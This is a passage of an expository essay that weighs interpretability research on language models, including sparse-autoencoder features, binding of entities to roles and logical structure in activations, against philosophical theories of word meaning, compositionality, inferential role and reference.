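Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that features need not be parts of meanings just because an autoencoder rebuilds the network's vectors by adding them up. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and we can rebuild many words from a shared stock of them. But the columns depend on the font and the position of the print, and we can't learn anything from them about what the words mean.

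The analogy shows that rebuilding a vector isn't enough, but a feature may respond mainly to mentions of salt, whereas a strip of paper doesn't turn up mainly in words for food. Grindrod accepts that this difference is suggestive, and so examines what the features respond to.

His main example comes from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". He used an online display of 4,096 features from a transformer with one layer. Four features were noticeably active on "growing":

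| What the feature responds to | Activation, % of maximum |
|---|---|
| "Grow" and its other forms | 45.44 |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15.02 |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Physical verbs, often about parts of the body | 8.29 |

Each figure compares an activation with a maximum, so the figures are not shares of the word's meaning. Grindrod chose the example because so few features were active, which makes it the most favorable kind of case for decomposition. He finds that the "grow" feature carries nearly all of the core meaning, while the others capture the word's form and its role in the sentence. The features do not break "grow" down into simpler meanings such as "become" and "larger".

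Grindrod links the feature for physical verbs to the mention of a mouth, but such a network processes text from left to right, so it had not reached "mouth" when it processed "growing". The feature therefore can't reflect that mention, though it may help to predict a part of the body.

A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B looks no more promising. It includes features for references to air conditioning systems, the "namespace" keyword in computer code, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials. Some autoencoders have up to 34 million features, far more than any language has words, so they don't need to find a small stock of basic meanings.

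Fodor raised a further problem for decomposition, which he called the residuum problem. Everything red is coloured, so "colour" looks like part of the meaning of "red". The rest of the meaning, the residuum, must then be whatever distinguishes red from other colours. But only coloured things could have this residuum, so it would pick out red things on its own, and "colour" would be redundant. Grindrod thinks features make the problem worse because they vary in strength, and it is hard to say what "king" would mean with half as much *royal* in it.

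He leaves the problem open, but vectors may suggest an answer. If we subtract the average vector for all the colour words from the vector for "red", the remainder is a direction from the middle of the colours towards red. We can understand it as a difference from the other colours, though it isn't the meaning of any possible word, just as "three miles north" isn't a place. This makes sense of the residuum by treating it as a relation, which is closer to Saussure than to Katz and Fodor.

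### Lily and the blue square

The penalty on activity, the second term of the loss, also pushes features away from basic meanings. One result is feature absorption. An autoencoder could have a feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily", and activate both whenever "Lily" occurs. But the penalty is smaller if the "Lily" feature also represents that the name is a woman's, and the general feature activates for every woman's name except "Lily". The general feature then has an exception that nothing in the meaning of "woman's name" explains.

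The other result is feature composition. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, used two at a time, can describe any coloured shape. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination. Suppose *blue* and *square* are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the network's vector is their sum. With two separate features, each has an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single *blue square* feature along the diagonal needs an activation of only √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, so the loss is lower with the combined feature. A larger dictionary can therefore produce features that are further from the basic parts.

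Engineers have tried to correct this with Matryoshka autoencoders, whose features form nested groups. The autoencoder is trained to minimize the total error from rebuilding x with the first group alone, then with the first two, and so on. Features in the first group are used every time, so they need to be useful for many texts. Grindrod reports that this reduces absorption and composition. But in his sample from Gemma 2 2B, what should be the most general group includes a feature for just-in-time compilation, a technique for running computer programs, while a feature for the word "the" is in the most specific group. These divisions may be useful for predicting text, but they don't look like the basic parts of word meanings.

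### Which features belong in the web?

Grindrod concludes that features are not the parts of word meanings and proposes a single holistic network whose nodes are words and features, with stronger links between those that are closer in meaning.

Grindrod adds the condition that the features must be countable. Features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another direction between any two. If every direction were a feature, the network would have infinitely many nodes. Grindrod replies that most of the directions in between mean nothing. He doesn't expect to find a meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between the features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall.

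Grindrod needs meaningful directions to have gaps between them, however, and countability doesn't guarantee that. Fractions are countable, yet there is always another fraction between any two. Gaps are plausible for salt and air conditioning but less so for temperature, where "warm" lies between "hot" and "cool", and Grindrod allows that some meanings may be continuous. A holist could also do without the network and work directly with distances, which are just as well defined among infinitely many points.

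A more serious difficulty is deciding which features to include. Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They added features one at a time from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that made the rebuilt vectors more accurate had captured something the smaller dictionary missed, while one that made them less accurate duplicated something already there. Larger dictionaries contained both kinds. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close match in a dictionary of 768.

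Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, to see whether features have parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

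The parts of "Einstein" mix biography with spelling, so they don't define it. They also leave a lot out, as the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. But if they are even roughly right, the entries in a large dictionary can be broken down further, and a small dictionary is missing some entries.

Grindrod declines to rely on this work because, he says, it examined "just two SAEs", but Leask and colleagues compared features across ten, eight from GPT-2 Small and two from Gemma 2 2B, although they broke down the entries of only one. Their finding supports his case against decomposition but also raises a problem for his alternative. Unlike a language's list of words, the list of features depends on how large a dictionary the researcher chose, so the structure of a network with features as nodes would partly depend on that choice. Researchers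 are still looking for better units, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a framework of "atomic interpretable units" for judging what autoencoders find.

### Moving "winter" towards "beautiful"

Researchers can also study relations among meanings without a dictionary of features. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used antonyms to define directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. They used the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models store in their weights for single tokens.

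They measured where 301 words fell on each scale and compared the results with a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations between scales matched better. If people tend to rate soft things as kind, the two scales correlate in the survey, and they generally correlate in the model too. Across all pairs of scales, the correlations in the 12-billion-weight model and those in the survey correlated at 0.82.

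Since the 1950s psychologists have found that three underlying dimensions account for much of the variation in such ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity. In the Gemma models, three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across the 28 scales; they would have accounted for about 11 per cent if the scales had been unrelated. The main one was clearly evaluation and another roughly matched activity, but the remaining one had more to do with being colourful or bland than with potency.

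These dimensions are far too coarse to be the basic meanings that decomposition needs. In the survey, "tornado", "child" and "puppies" all fell at the same end of the activity dimension. The analysis also doesn't show that there are exactly three parts with these names, because any three axes that span the same space would preserve as much information.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the models use these relations. They moved a word's stored vector along one scale and asked the model about the word on another. When they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel". A little algebra predicts this. If the directions d and e have length 1 and we move a word w by an amount s along d, its position on e becomes

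(w + sd) · e = w · e + s(d · e)

so it shifts by s times the cosine of the angle between the two scales. The models' answers followed the same pattern, with larger side effects for more closely aligned scales. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most aligned pairs.

Such side effects seem partly to reflect how people associate qualities such as "beautiful" and "kind", and not just the accidental interference that superposition causes. When the researchers transformed the space to remove correlations between its directions, its agreement with the survey of human ratings fell by about 20 per cent.

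This supports holism better than Grindrod's network of features does, because it concerns relations that affect what the model writes and needs no list of basic units. It also shows that the instability is limited, since moving "winter" changes its distances to the other 300 words but not the 44,850 distances among those words.

An atomist can accept all of this and still deny that it concerns meaning. A skier who finds winter kind and a farmer who finds it cruel disagree about winter, and they can disagree only because they mean the same season. On this view, the survey and the vectors both record what people associate with winter, not what "winter" means. A holist could reply that some relations, such as winter's place between autumn and spring, belong to the meaning of "winter", while others are only opinions about it. But Quine, a holist himself, argued that nobody can make that distinction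 without circular reasoning, and it isn't made in Kozlowski and colleagues' scales either.

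## Does a network represent how words combine and what follows from a sentence?

Knowing what "dog", "bites" and "man" mean is not enough to tell "Dog bites man" from "Man bites dog". According to the principle of compositionality, usually credited to Frege, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. This explains how people can understand sentences nobody has written before, such as "The bishop bit the goalkeeper's accountant".

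Adding word vectors together preserves information about which words a sentence contains but not how they combine. If the vector for "dog" is (2, 1) and the vector for "man" is (0, 3), their sum is (2, 4) in either order. Adding a vector for "bites" therefore gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same total, and who bit whom can't be determined in any later step that receives only that total.

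A network could avoid this by having unrelated vectors for dog-as-biter and dog-as-bitten. But a thousand nouns in ten roles would need ten thousand vectors, and what the network learned about "dog" in one role would be no help with "dog" in another. People's knowledge of a word carries over from one role to another. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John". They argued that researchers could explain this with a neural network only if the network implemented a system of symbols.

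### Fillers and roles

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a way to store both words and their roles in vectors. It gives each word a vector, called the filler, and each role another vector. It then binds each filler to its role by taking their outer product, a table of every number in one vector multiplied by every number in the other, and adds up the resulting tables.

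Let the role of biter be (1, 0) and the role of bitten be (0, 1). (The verb would need a third role and longer role vectors, so we leave it out.) Binding "dog" to biter gives a table with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). Binding "man" to bitten gives the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). If we add these together, and do the same for the other sentence, the two sentences no longer look alike:

| | Dog bites man | Man bites dog |
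|---|---|---|
| First row | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Second row | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

We find the biter in "Dog bites man" by taking the dot product of each row of its table with (1, 0). The first row gives 2 and the second gives 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for "dog". The same calculation on the other table gives (0, 3), the vector for "man".

The roles don't have to be at right angles. If bitten is (1, 1) instead, the table for "Dog bites man" has the rows (2, 0) and (4, 3). Multiplying by (1, 0) now gives (2, 4), a mixture of the two words. But the vector (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with biter and 0 with bitten, and multiplying by it gives (2, 1) again. In general, for fillers f and roles r:

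T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

Tuⱼ = f₁(r₁ · uⱼ) + f₂(r₂ · uⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

where uⱼ has a dot product of 1 with role j and 0 with all the others. We can always find such a vector unless some role vector is a sum of multiples of the others, so role vectors with two dimensions can separate only two roles.

### Which country does Bob live in?

Smolensky's scheme shows that vectors can store combinations, but not that trained networks use them this way. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for binding in one of Meta's LLaMA models. They gave it short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. The weights can supply the capital of Thailand, but they can't connect Thailand with this Bob, so the network has to make that connection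 in its activations.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the network marks Alice and France with one label and Bob and Thailand with another, then answers by looking for the country whose label matches the person's. They also proposed that it attaches the labels by simple addition:

activations at "France" = f(France) + b(1)

activations at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(2)

People's names get labels in the same way, from a matching set of vectors. To estimate b(2) − b(1), the researchers subtracted the activations at the first country in a text from those at the second, and averaged the result over many texts. They then added this average to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", which should swap the two labels.

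The table shows how often LLaMA's answers, on a scoring that corrects for its general preference for some answers, still matched the original text:

| Labels exchanged | First person, % | Second person, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| People only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Exchanging both sets of labels should give Alice and France matching labels again, and the original answers did return. This suggests that the zeros did not occur simply because the edits had broken the computation. When the researchers used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent or higher.

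The same mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and labels from one task worked in others. But a model solved one question-answering task in a different way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

The labels may largely record the order of items. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that a subspace of the activations mainly encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and that changing the activations in this subspace affects which attribute the model assigns to which entity.

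Order becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of texts that separate three ways of finding an answer. One text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second text into the run on the first:

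- If the activations encode a place in the list, the answer should be "jam", because Ann came second and jam is now the second item.
- If they encode the name "Ann", it should be "ale", which Ann loves in the first text.
- If they point directly to the answer "pie", it should be "pie".

With 20 groups of items, place in the list almost completely determined the output near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of it in the middle, where the network relied more on the other two mechanisms. A model that combined all three predicted the networks' next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. The pattern held across nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights.

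These experiments are good evidence that networks bind, but they did not test whether a network can work out which one bites in "Dog bites man". Alice could not be the country and France could not be the resident, so the network only had to work out which items belonged together. Adding matching labels to the vectors of paired items is enough for that, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. Adding the vectors for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand together, labels included, would give the same total whoever lived where.

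### Who will see the chef?

A single vector that summarises a whole sentence does need something like fillers and roles. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, examined sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." They drew subjects and objects from the same list of 77 occupations, so a record of which words occurred would not be enough to tell who saw whom. They used the activations at the full stop, where earlier research had found a summary of the sentence, in three language models, including Qwen3-8B and OLMo2-13B.

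They fitted a formula to these activations:

h = W(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + f₃r₃ᵀ) + b

The three pairs are the subject, verb and object, each with its role. The matrix W turns the table of products into a vector of the right length. The formula accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in each language model's activations, and more than 90 per cent in models designed to turn sentences into vectors. Researchers also replaced the activations with the formula's approximation in small networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, and the networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time.

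Zhang and McCoy also tested whether language models use this structure. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "actor". Copying activations from a sentence about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". They then used the formula to calculate the difference between the two sentences' activations, instead of running the model on both. The effects were nearly identical to those of copying at every layer and position, with a correlation above 0.999 for all three language models.

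However, the formula in this last test is too flexible to show that the network has one vector for "linguist" that it binds to different roles. Its fillers had 128 dimensions, while the sentences used only 77 occupations and five verbs, so each word could have a direction independent of all the others. W could then map each combination of word and role to any vector. Linguist-as-subject and linguist-as-object might have nothing in common, as in the wasteful scheme with ten thousand vectors. The good fit would show only that the subject, verb and object each make a separate contribution.

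A better test is to leave some combinations out of the fitting and see whether the formula predicts them. Zhang and McCoy report that it does, in what they call an exploratory experiment. This supports shared fillers much more directly than the near-perfect correlations do. However, they used only sentences that follow one pattern, and left sentences inside other sentences, such as "The chef thinks the actor saw the linguist", for future work.

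### From features to propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers raises a related objection to lists of features in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025). Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active when a system represents "Kill humans" and when it represents "Don't kill humans". To tell these apart, researchers need to identify propositions, which are what sentences express and can be true or false. On one standard view, propositions are structures made of concepts, and filler-role binding is one way a network might build them.

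Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to a proposition. A system might believe that a war has started, want one to start, or only suppose that one has in order to work out what would follow. Chalmers calls the search for these attitudes propositional interpretability. Its long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. Chalmers expects a network's weights to encode lasting beliefs like this and its activations to encode current judgements, so some of the attitudes in the record would have to come from the weights.

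The binding experiments provide little evidence about attitudes such as belief. Feng and Steinhardt make clear that when they write that a model "believes" a text, this is only shorthand for its answers fitting the text. The answers would be the same if the model treated Alice and Bob as characters in a story. To find an attitude, researchers could put the same proposition in an assertion, a denial, a supposition and a wish, and look for activations that distinguish these uses whatever the proposition is about.

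Chalmers avoids the question of whether neural networks have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat might have these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This makes the project easier to begin, but it means finding such an attitude in a network won't show that the network means anything in the way a speaker does.

### Meaning as inferential role

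Working out what follows from a supposition is a kind of inference, and some philosophers explain meaning through inference. Logical words are the clearest case. From "It is cold" and "It is wet" we can infer "It is cold and wet", and from that we can infer either part. Anyone who has mastered these two rules seems to know what "and" means, without needing to find anything in the world that it names.

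Wilfrid Sellars extended the idea to ordinary words. The inference from "It is raining" to "The streets will be wet" depends on what rain is, not on logical form, and for Sellars such inferences help give "rain" its meaning. Gilbert Harman gave a similar account of thought, in which a concept's role includes its part in perception and action as well as reasoning. Ned Block treated this role as one part of meaning and a connection to the world as another.

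Robert Brandom explains meaning mainly through the rules for giving reasons. Someone who makes a claim commits to it and may have to defend it. A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't take "red" to follow from "scarlet" or to rule out "green", so on Brandom's view it has not grasped the concept.

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among a system's other internal states, and that language models probably have meaning of broadly this kind. If so, researchers can determine whether a model has meaning only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not by looking at its design, training data or objective.

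To capture what words mean, a network must represent more than which words are alike. "Hot" and "cold" have similar neighbours in a space of word vectors, but "The soup is hot" rules out "The soup is cold".

The main objection is that a network learns associations, which are not inferences. "Salt" makes "pepper" more likely but doesn't imply it. Whether an inference is correct also doesn't depend on how many people draw it. If most writers committed the same fallacy, a network trained on their text would have a lower loss by predicting it.

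*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, reviews two replies to a closely related worry, that concepts need standards of correct use. One is that other people's assessments can supply the standard, and people do assess what language models write. The other is that training, like natural selection, gives internal states functions. If a state's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, its activation for the Brooklyn Bridge is an error.

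The reply about functions works better for bridges than for fallacies. Training on text selects states that help predict what people write, so a state that helps predict a popular fallacy is performing its function. Further training that rewards correct answers would supply a better standard, but that standard would come from the people who decide which answers are correct, as in the reply about assessment.

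### From Dallas to Austin

We can ask whether a network takes the intermediate steps an inference requires. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They identified features in the model and estimated how strongly each affected the others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

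They then replaced the activity of the Texas features with activity that represented California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin would have favoured "Austin". The edit therefore controls for the possibility that the Texas features are active but do not affect the answer.

A network could get from Dallas to Austin by chaining two associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas with "capital" to Austin. To separate inference from stored association, researchers could begin a prompt about the capital of Dallas's state with "Suppose Dallas were in Ohio". Someone reasoning from that supposition would answer "Columbus", while the usual association would still lead to Texas and then to Austin.

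### The same argument about weather and finance

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, controlled for subject matter instead. They had the language model GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps and rewrite each for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The weather version of one argument begins "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop", and the finance version begins with a company whose earnings are high enough to cover its interest payments. The later steps follow the same logical pattern in both.

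For each step t, the researchers averaged a network's final-layer activations over the words in that step to get a vector yₜ. They compared these positions, and also the changes from one step to the next, which they call velocity:

vₜ = yₜ₊₁ − yₜ

Their third measure, curvature, depends on how sharply the path turns at each step and how far it travels. The table shows the average similarity between arguments that share a logical form, a topic or a language in Qwen3 0.6B, one of the six models they tested:

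| What the arguments share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The positions of the activations depend mostly on language, but the way the activations change is most similar between arguments with the same logical form. Shuffling the steps hardly changed the similarity in position, but it reduced every similarity score for velocity and curvature to 0.04 or below. Results were similar for the other models.

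Zhou and colleagues conclude that networks absorb logical structure and that this challenges the view of language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns without understanding. The experiment shows that the similarity isn't due to shared topics or vocabulary, but arguments with the same logical form also share much of their wording. In both the weather and finance versions, the opening steps have the form "If …, then …", the next ones state facts, and the conclusions contain phrases such as "from [1] and [5]". A network that registered only these sentence types might follow a similar path through both arguments, and shuffling the steps would disrupt that path too.

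We can remove this difficulty by changing the logic while keeping the wording. After "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop", one version would add that moisture is converging and conclude that thunderclouds develop. The other would add that thunderclouds are developing and conclude that moisture is converging. Both arguments have the same types of sentences in the same order, but only the first is valid. If velocity and curvature separated valid arguments from invalid ones across many topics, the case that the network represents logical structure would be much stronger. Researchers would still need to edit the activations to find out whether the network uses that structure, and Zhou and colleagues did not attempt this.

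### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz combine results like these in a theory of understanding as grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers.

A network has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The feature responds most strongly only when that bridge is present, so it doesn't just represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge.

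A network has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts to form facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or keeps track of a changing situation. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is an example.

In principled understanding, the network finds a rule that connects many facts. The main example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and others trained on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which comes to 13 after one full turn. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and to combine them with rules such as this one:

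cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Angles that differ by a full turn have the same cosine, so the network didn't need a separate step to find the remainder. It repeated the calculation at five frequencies and combined the scores to find the right answer.

This result is the best reply to the claim that networks learn only associations. The network went from memorizing particular sums to calculating the answers to sums it hadn't been trained on, and the researchers could separate the two abilities by switching off different parts of it. But its training examples were all correct, whereas the text language models learn from often contains bad reasoning, so its success doesn't show that a language model will learn the rules of good inference from that text.

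### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz stress that a network can have mechanisms from all three tiers, and much cruder ones, running in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. Another responds to Jordan's name and promotes basketball while suppressing the alternatives. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer and separately computes its final digits. Similarly, the direct route from Dallas to Austin runs alongside the one through Texas.

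Memorised material and more general abilities seem to depend partly on different weights. Merullo and colleagues, cited by Beckmann and Queloz, measured how much small changes to a network's weights raise its average loss. The loss rises a lot when many inputs use the changed weights, but hardly at all when those weights matter only for a few memorised passages. When the researchers removed the weights that had little effect on the loss, the network became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived.

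Researchers have found a circuit in a language model that processes the logical form of syllogisms, but cruder mechanisms that respond to content can override it. Given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, the model readily accepts that all apples are fruits. Given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, it is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions. Beckmann and Queloz describe both arguments as valid, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the second argument moves from "all" to "some", which modern logic allows only with the added premise that apples exist.

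People also judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice this and override it, whereas a network's mechanisms seem to have little central control. This makes it harder to identify the meaning of "all" with its role in the network, because the word has one role in the logical circuit and another in the mechanisms that respond to apples and institutions. We couldn't determine which role is the meaning by counting how often each mechanism determines the answer, since a frequent inference can still be a bad one.

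## Can relations among words settle what the words are about?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters would lead the learner only to other strings, never to what the characters are about. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He raised it against programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and hoped neural networks could help by connecting the symbols with what a system senses.

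Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face the same problem, with vectors in place of symbols. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections a representation can have: with the thing it is about, with sights and movements, with other words, with what two speakers have agreed on, or with a store of facts. Only the first answers Harnad's question, because the rest connect representations with more representations.

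Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem its best-known form in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its replies may look sensible, but it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. The argument about language models runs:

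1. A model trained only on text has access only to expressions and the patterns they form.
2. Those patterns do not determine what the expressions are about.
3. A model can learn only what the material it has access to determines.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn what expressions are about.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The argument does not depend on this prediction, since it concerns what the replies are about, not how good they are. It does depend on step 2, and the best support for that step comes from two older arguments that are not about computers.

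### Any pattern fits any things

In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things has any structure we like.

The proof is short. Take a set A with a relation R, and any set B with the same number of members. Pair them off however you like, and call the pairing f. Now define a relation S on B by this rule:

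S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds

A and B now share a structure. For example, three people of different ages share a structure with Paris, Tuesday and a teaspoon. If Ann is older than Bob, and we paired Ann with Paris and Bob with Tuesday, then Paris stands in S to Tuesday. S is an artificial relation, but Russell's claim did not exclude it, and he accepted the objection.

Hilary Putnam later used a similar argument about reference. Let π be any one-to-one rearrangement of all objects. We reinterpret the language so that each name refers to π of whatever it used to refer to, and each predicate applies to π of whatever it used to apply to. Suppose π swaps Felix the cat with the Eiffel Tower and leaves everything else alone. "Felix" now refers to the tower, and "asleep" applies to the tower exactly when the cat is asleep. So "Felix is asleep" is true under the new interpretation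 whenever it was true under the old one, and the same goes for every other sentence. Even a complete list of true sentences would therefore not settle what its words refer to, and a language model learns from much less than that.

The obvious answer is that "Felix" refers to the cat because the cat, not the tower, has the right causal connection with people's use of the name. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the list, and that we can reinterpret "causal connection" along with the rest. David Lewis answered that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, not a sentence about it. That seems right, but it means that something besides the sentences has to fix what the words refer to.

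### Which words are male?

A small case shows how much a pattern can leave open. Here again are the invented counts for four words, with the extra context "gown" in the last column:

| | throne | work | he | she | gown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| queen | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| man | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| woman | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

If we leave out "gown" for now and exchange "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she", all sixteen counts stay the same. For instance, the count for "queen" with "she" and the count for "king" with "he" are both 8. So we cannot tell from the counts which words are male.

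The counts do not even distinguish gender from rank. Exchanging "queen" with "man", "throne" with "he" and "work" with "she" also leaves them unchanged. Altogether, eight ways of attaching the labels fit the counts equally well.

Real language is less symmetrical, as the "gown" column illustrates. Its four counts are all different, so exchanging any rows changes the column, and only the original labelling still fits. In a vocabulary of many thousands of words, including "beard" and "pregnancy" as well as "gown", exchanging the male words with the female ones is unlikely to leave all the counts unchanged.

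This lets a person who reads English work out which row belongs to "queen", but someone who doesn't would know only that one row has a 12 in its last column. A trader who sells five products in four shops could have the same twenty figures in his ledger, and no one could tell from the figures alone whether the last column is for gowns or turnips.

Lopsided counts do help once something else has narrowed the candidates. If we know that the rows stand for kinds of people and the last column for a garment that women wear more than men, only some of the matches make sense. Lewis proposed a general restriction of this kind, that words tend to refer to natural properties and relations, such as being older than someone, and not to contrived ones like S. This excludes Paris, Tuesday and the teaspoon, but not the trader's ledger, since selling turnips is as natural a relation as any in the original.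 Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly conclude that something in the world must have fixed at least part of our network of representations, because indefinitely many networks would be coherent and ours would otherwise fit the world only by a miracle.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does, and a network trained on millions of these recorded lives until it can predict the next few seconds of any of them. The network would connect the word "coconut" with how coconuts look and feel, but it would be learning from patterns in recordings, much as a language model learns from patterns in text. The recordings contain more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree. A recording is a record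 of coconuts because coconuts helped to cause it, and coconuts also helped to cause the text, through the people who wrote about them.

### Borrowed reference

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) builds on this connection. Suppose some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke texts you the same sentence. The trail doesn't mean anything, but Luke has said something false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved it. Luke had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read that sentence, and his one substantial belief about Peano is wrong, but he has still said something about Peano.

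Philosophers called externalists, led by Saul Kripke and Putnam, explain this by the history of the word. Luke took the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, and the ants did not. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because they use the word "elm" for whatever experts use it for.

Mandelkern and Linzen can accept the octopus argument's claim that patterns of words do not determine reference. But the words in a training corpus also have histories, and a speaker can use a word to refer without knowing its history. Luke, for example, can refer to Peano without knowing where the name came from. So a model's words may refer even if the model cannot learn what they refer to.

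On this account, whether a model can refer to something with a word depends on whether it belongs to a community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model looks more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learned to exchange text messages through a screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person who uses the screen to express his thoughts and wants, so we may count him as a speaker for reasons that have little to do with the text he has read.

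Kripke added a more troublesome condition, that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can be minimal, like those we attribute to small children, and leave open whether a model could have it.

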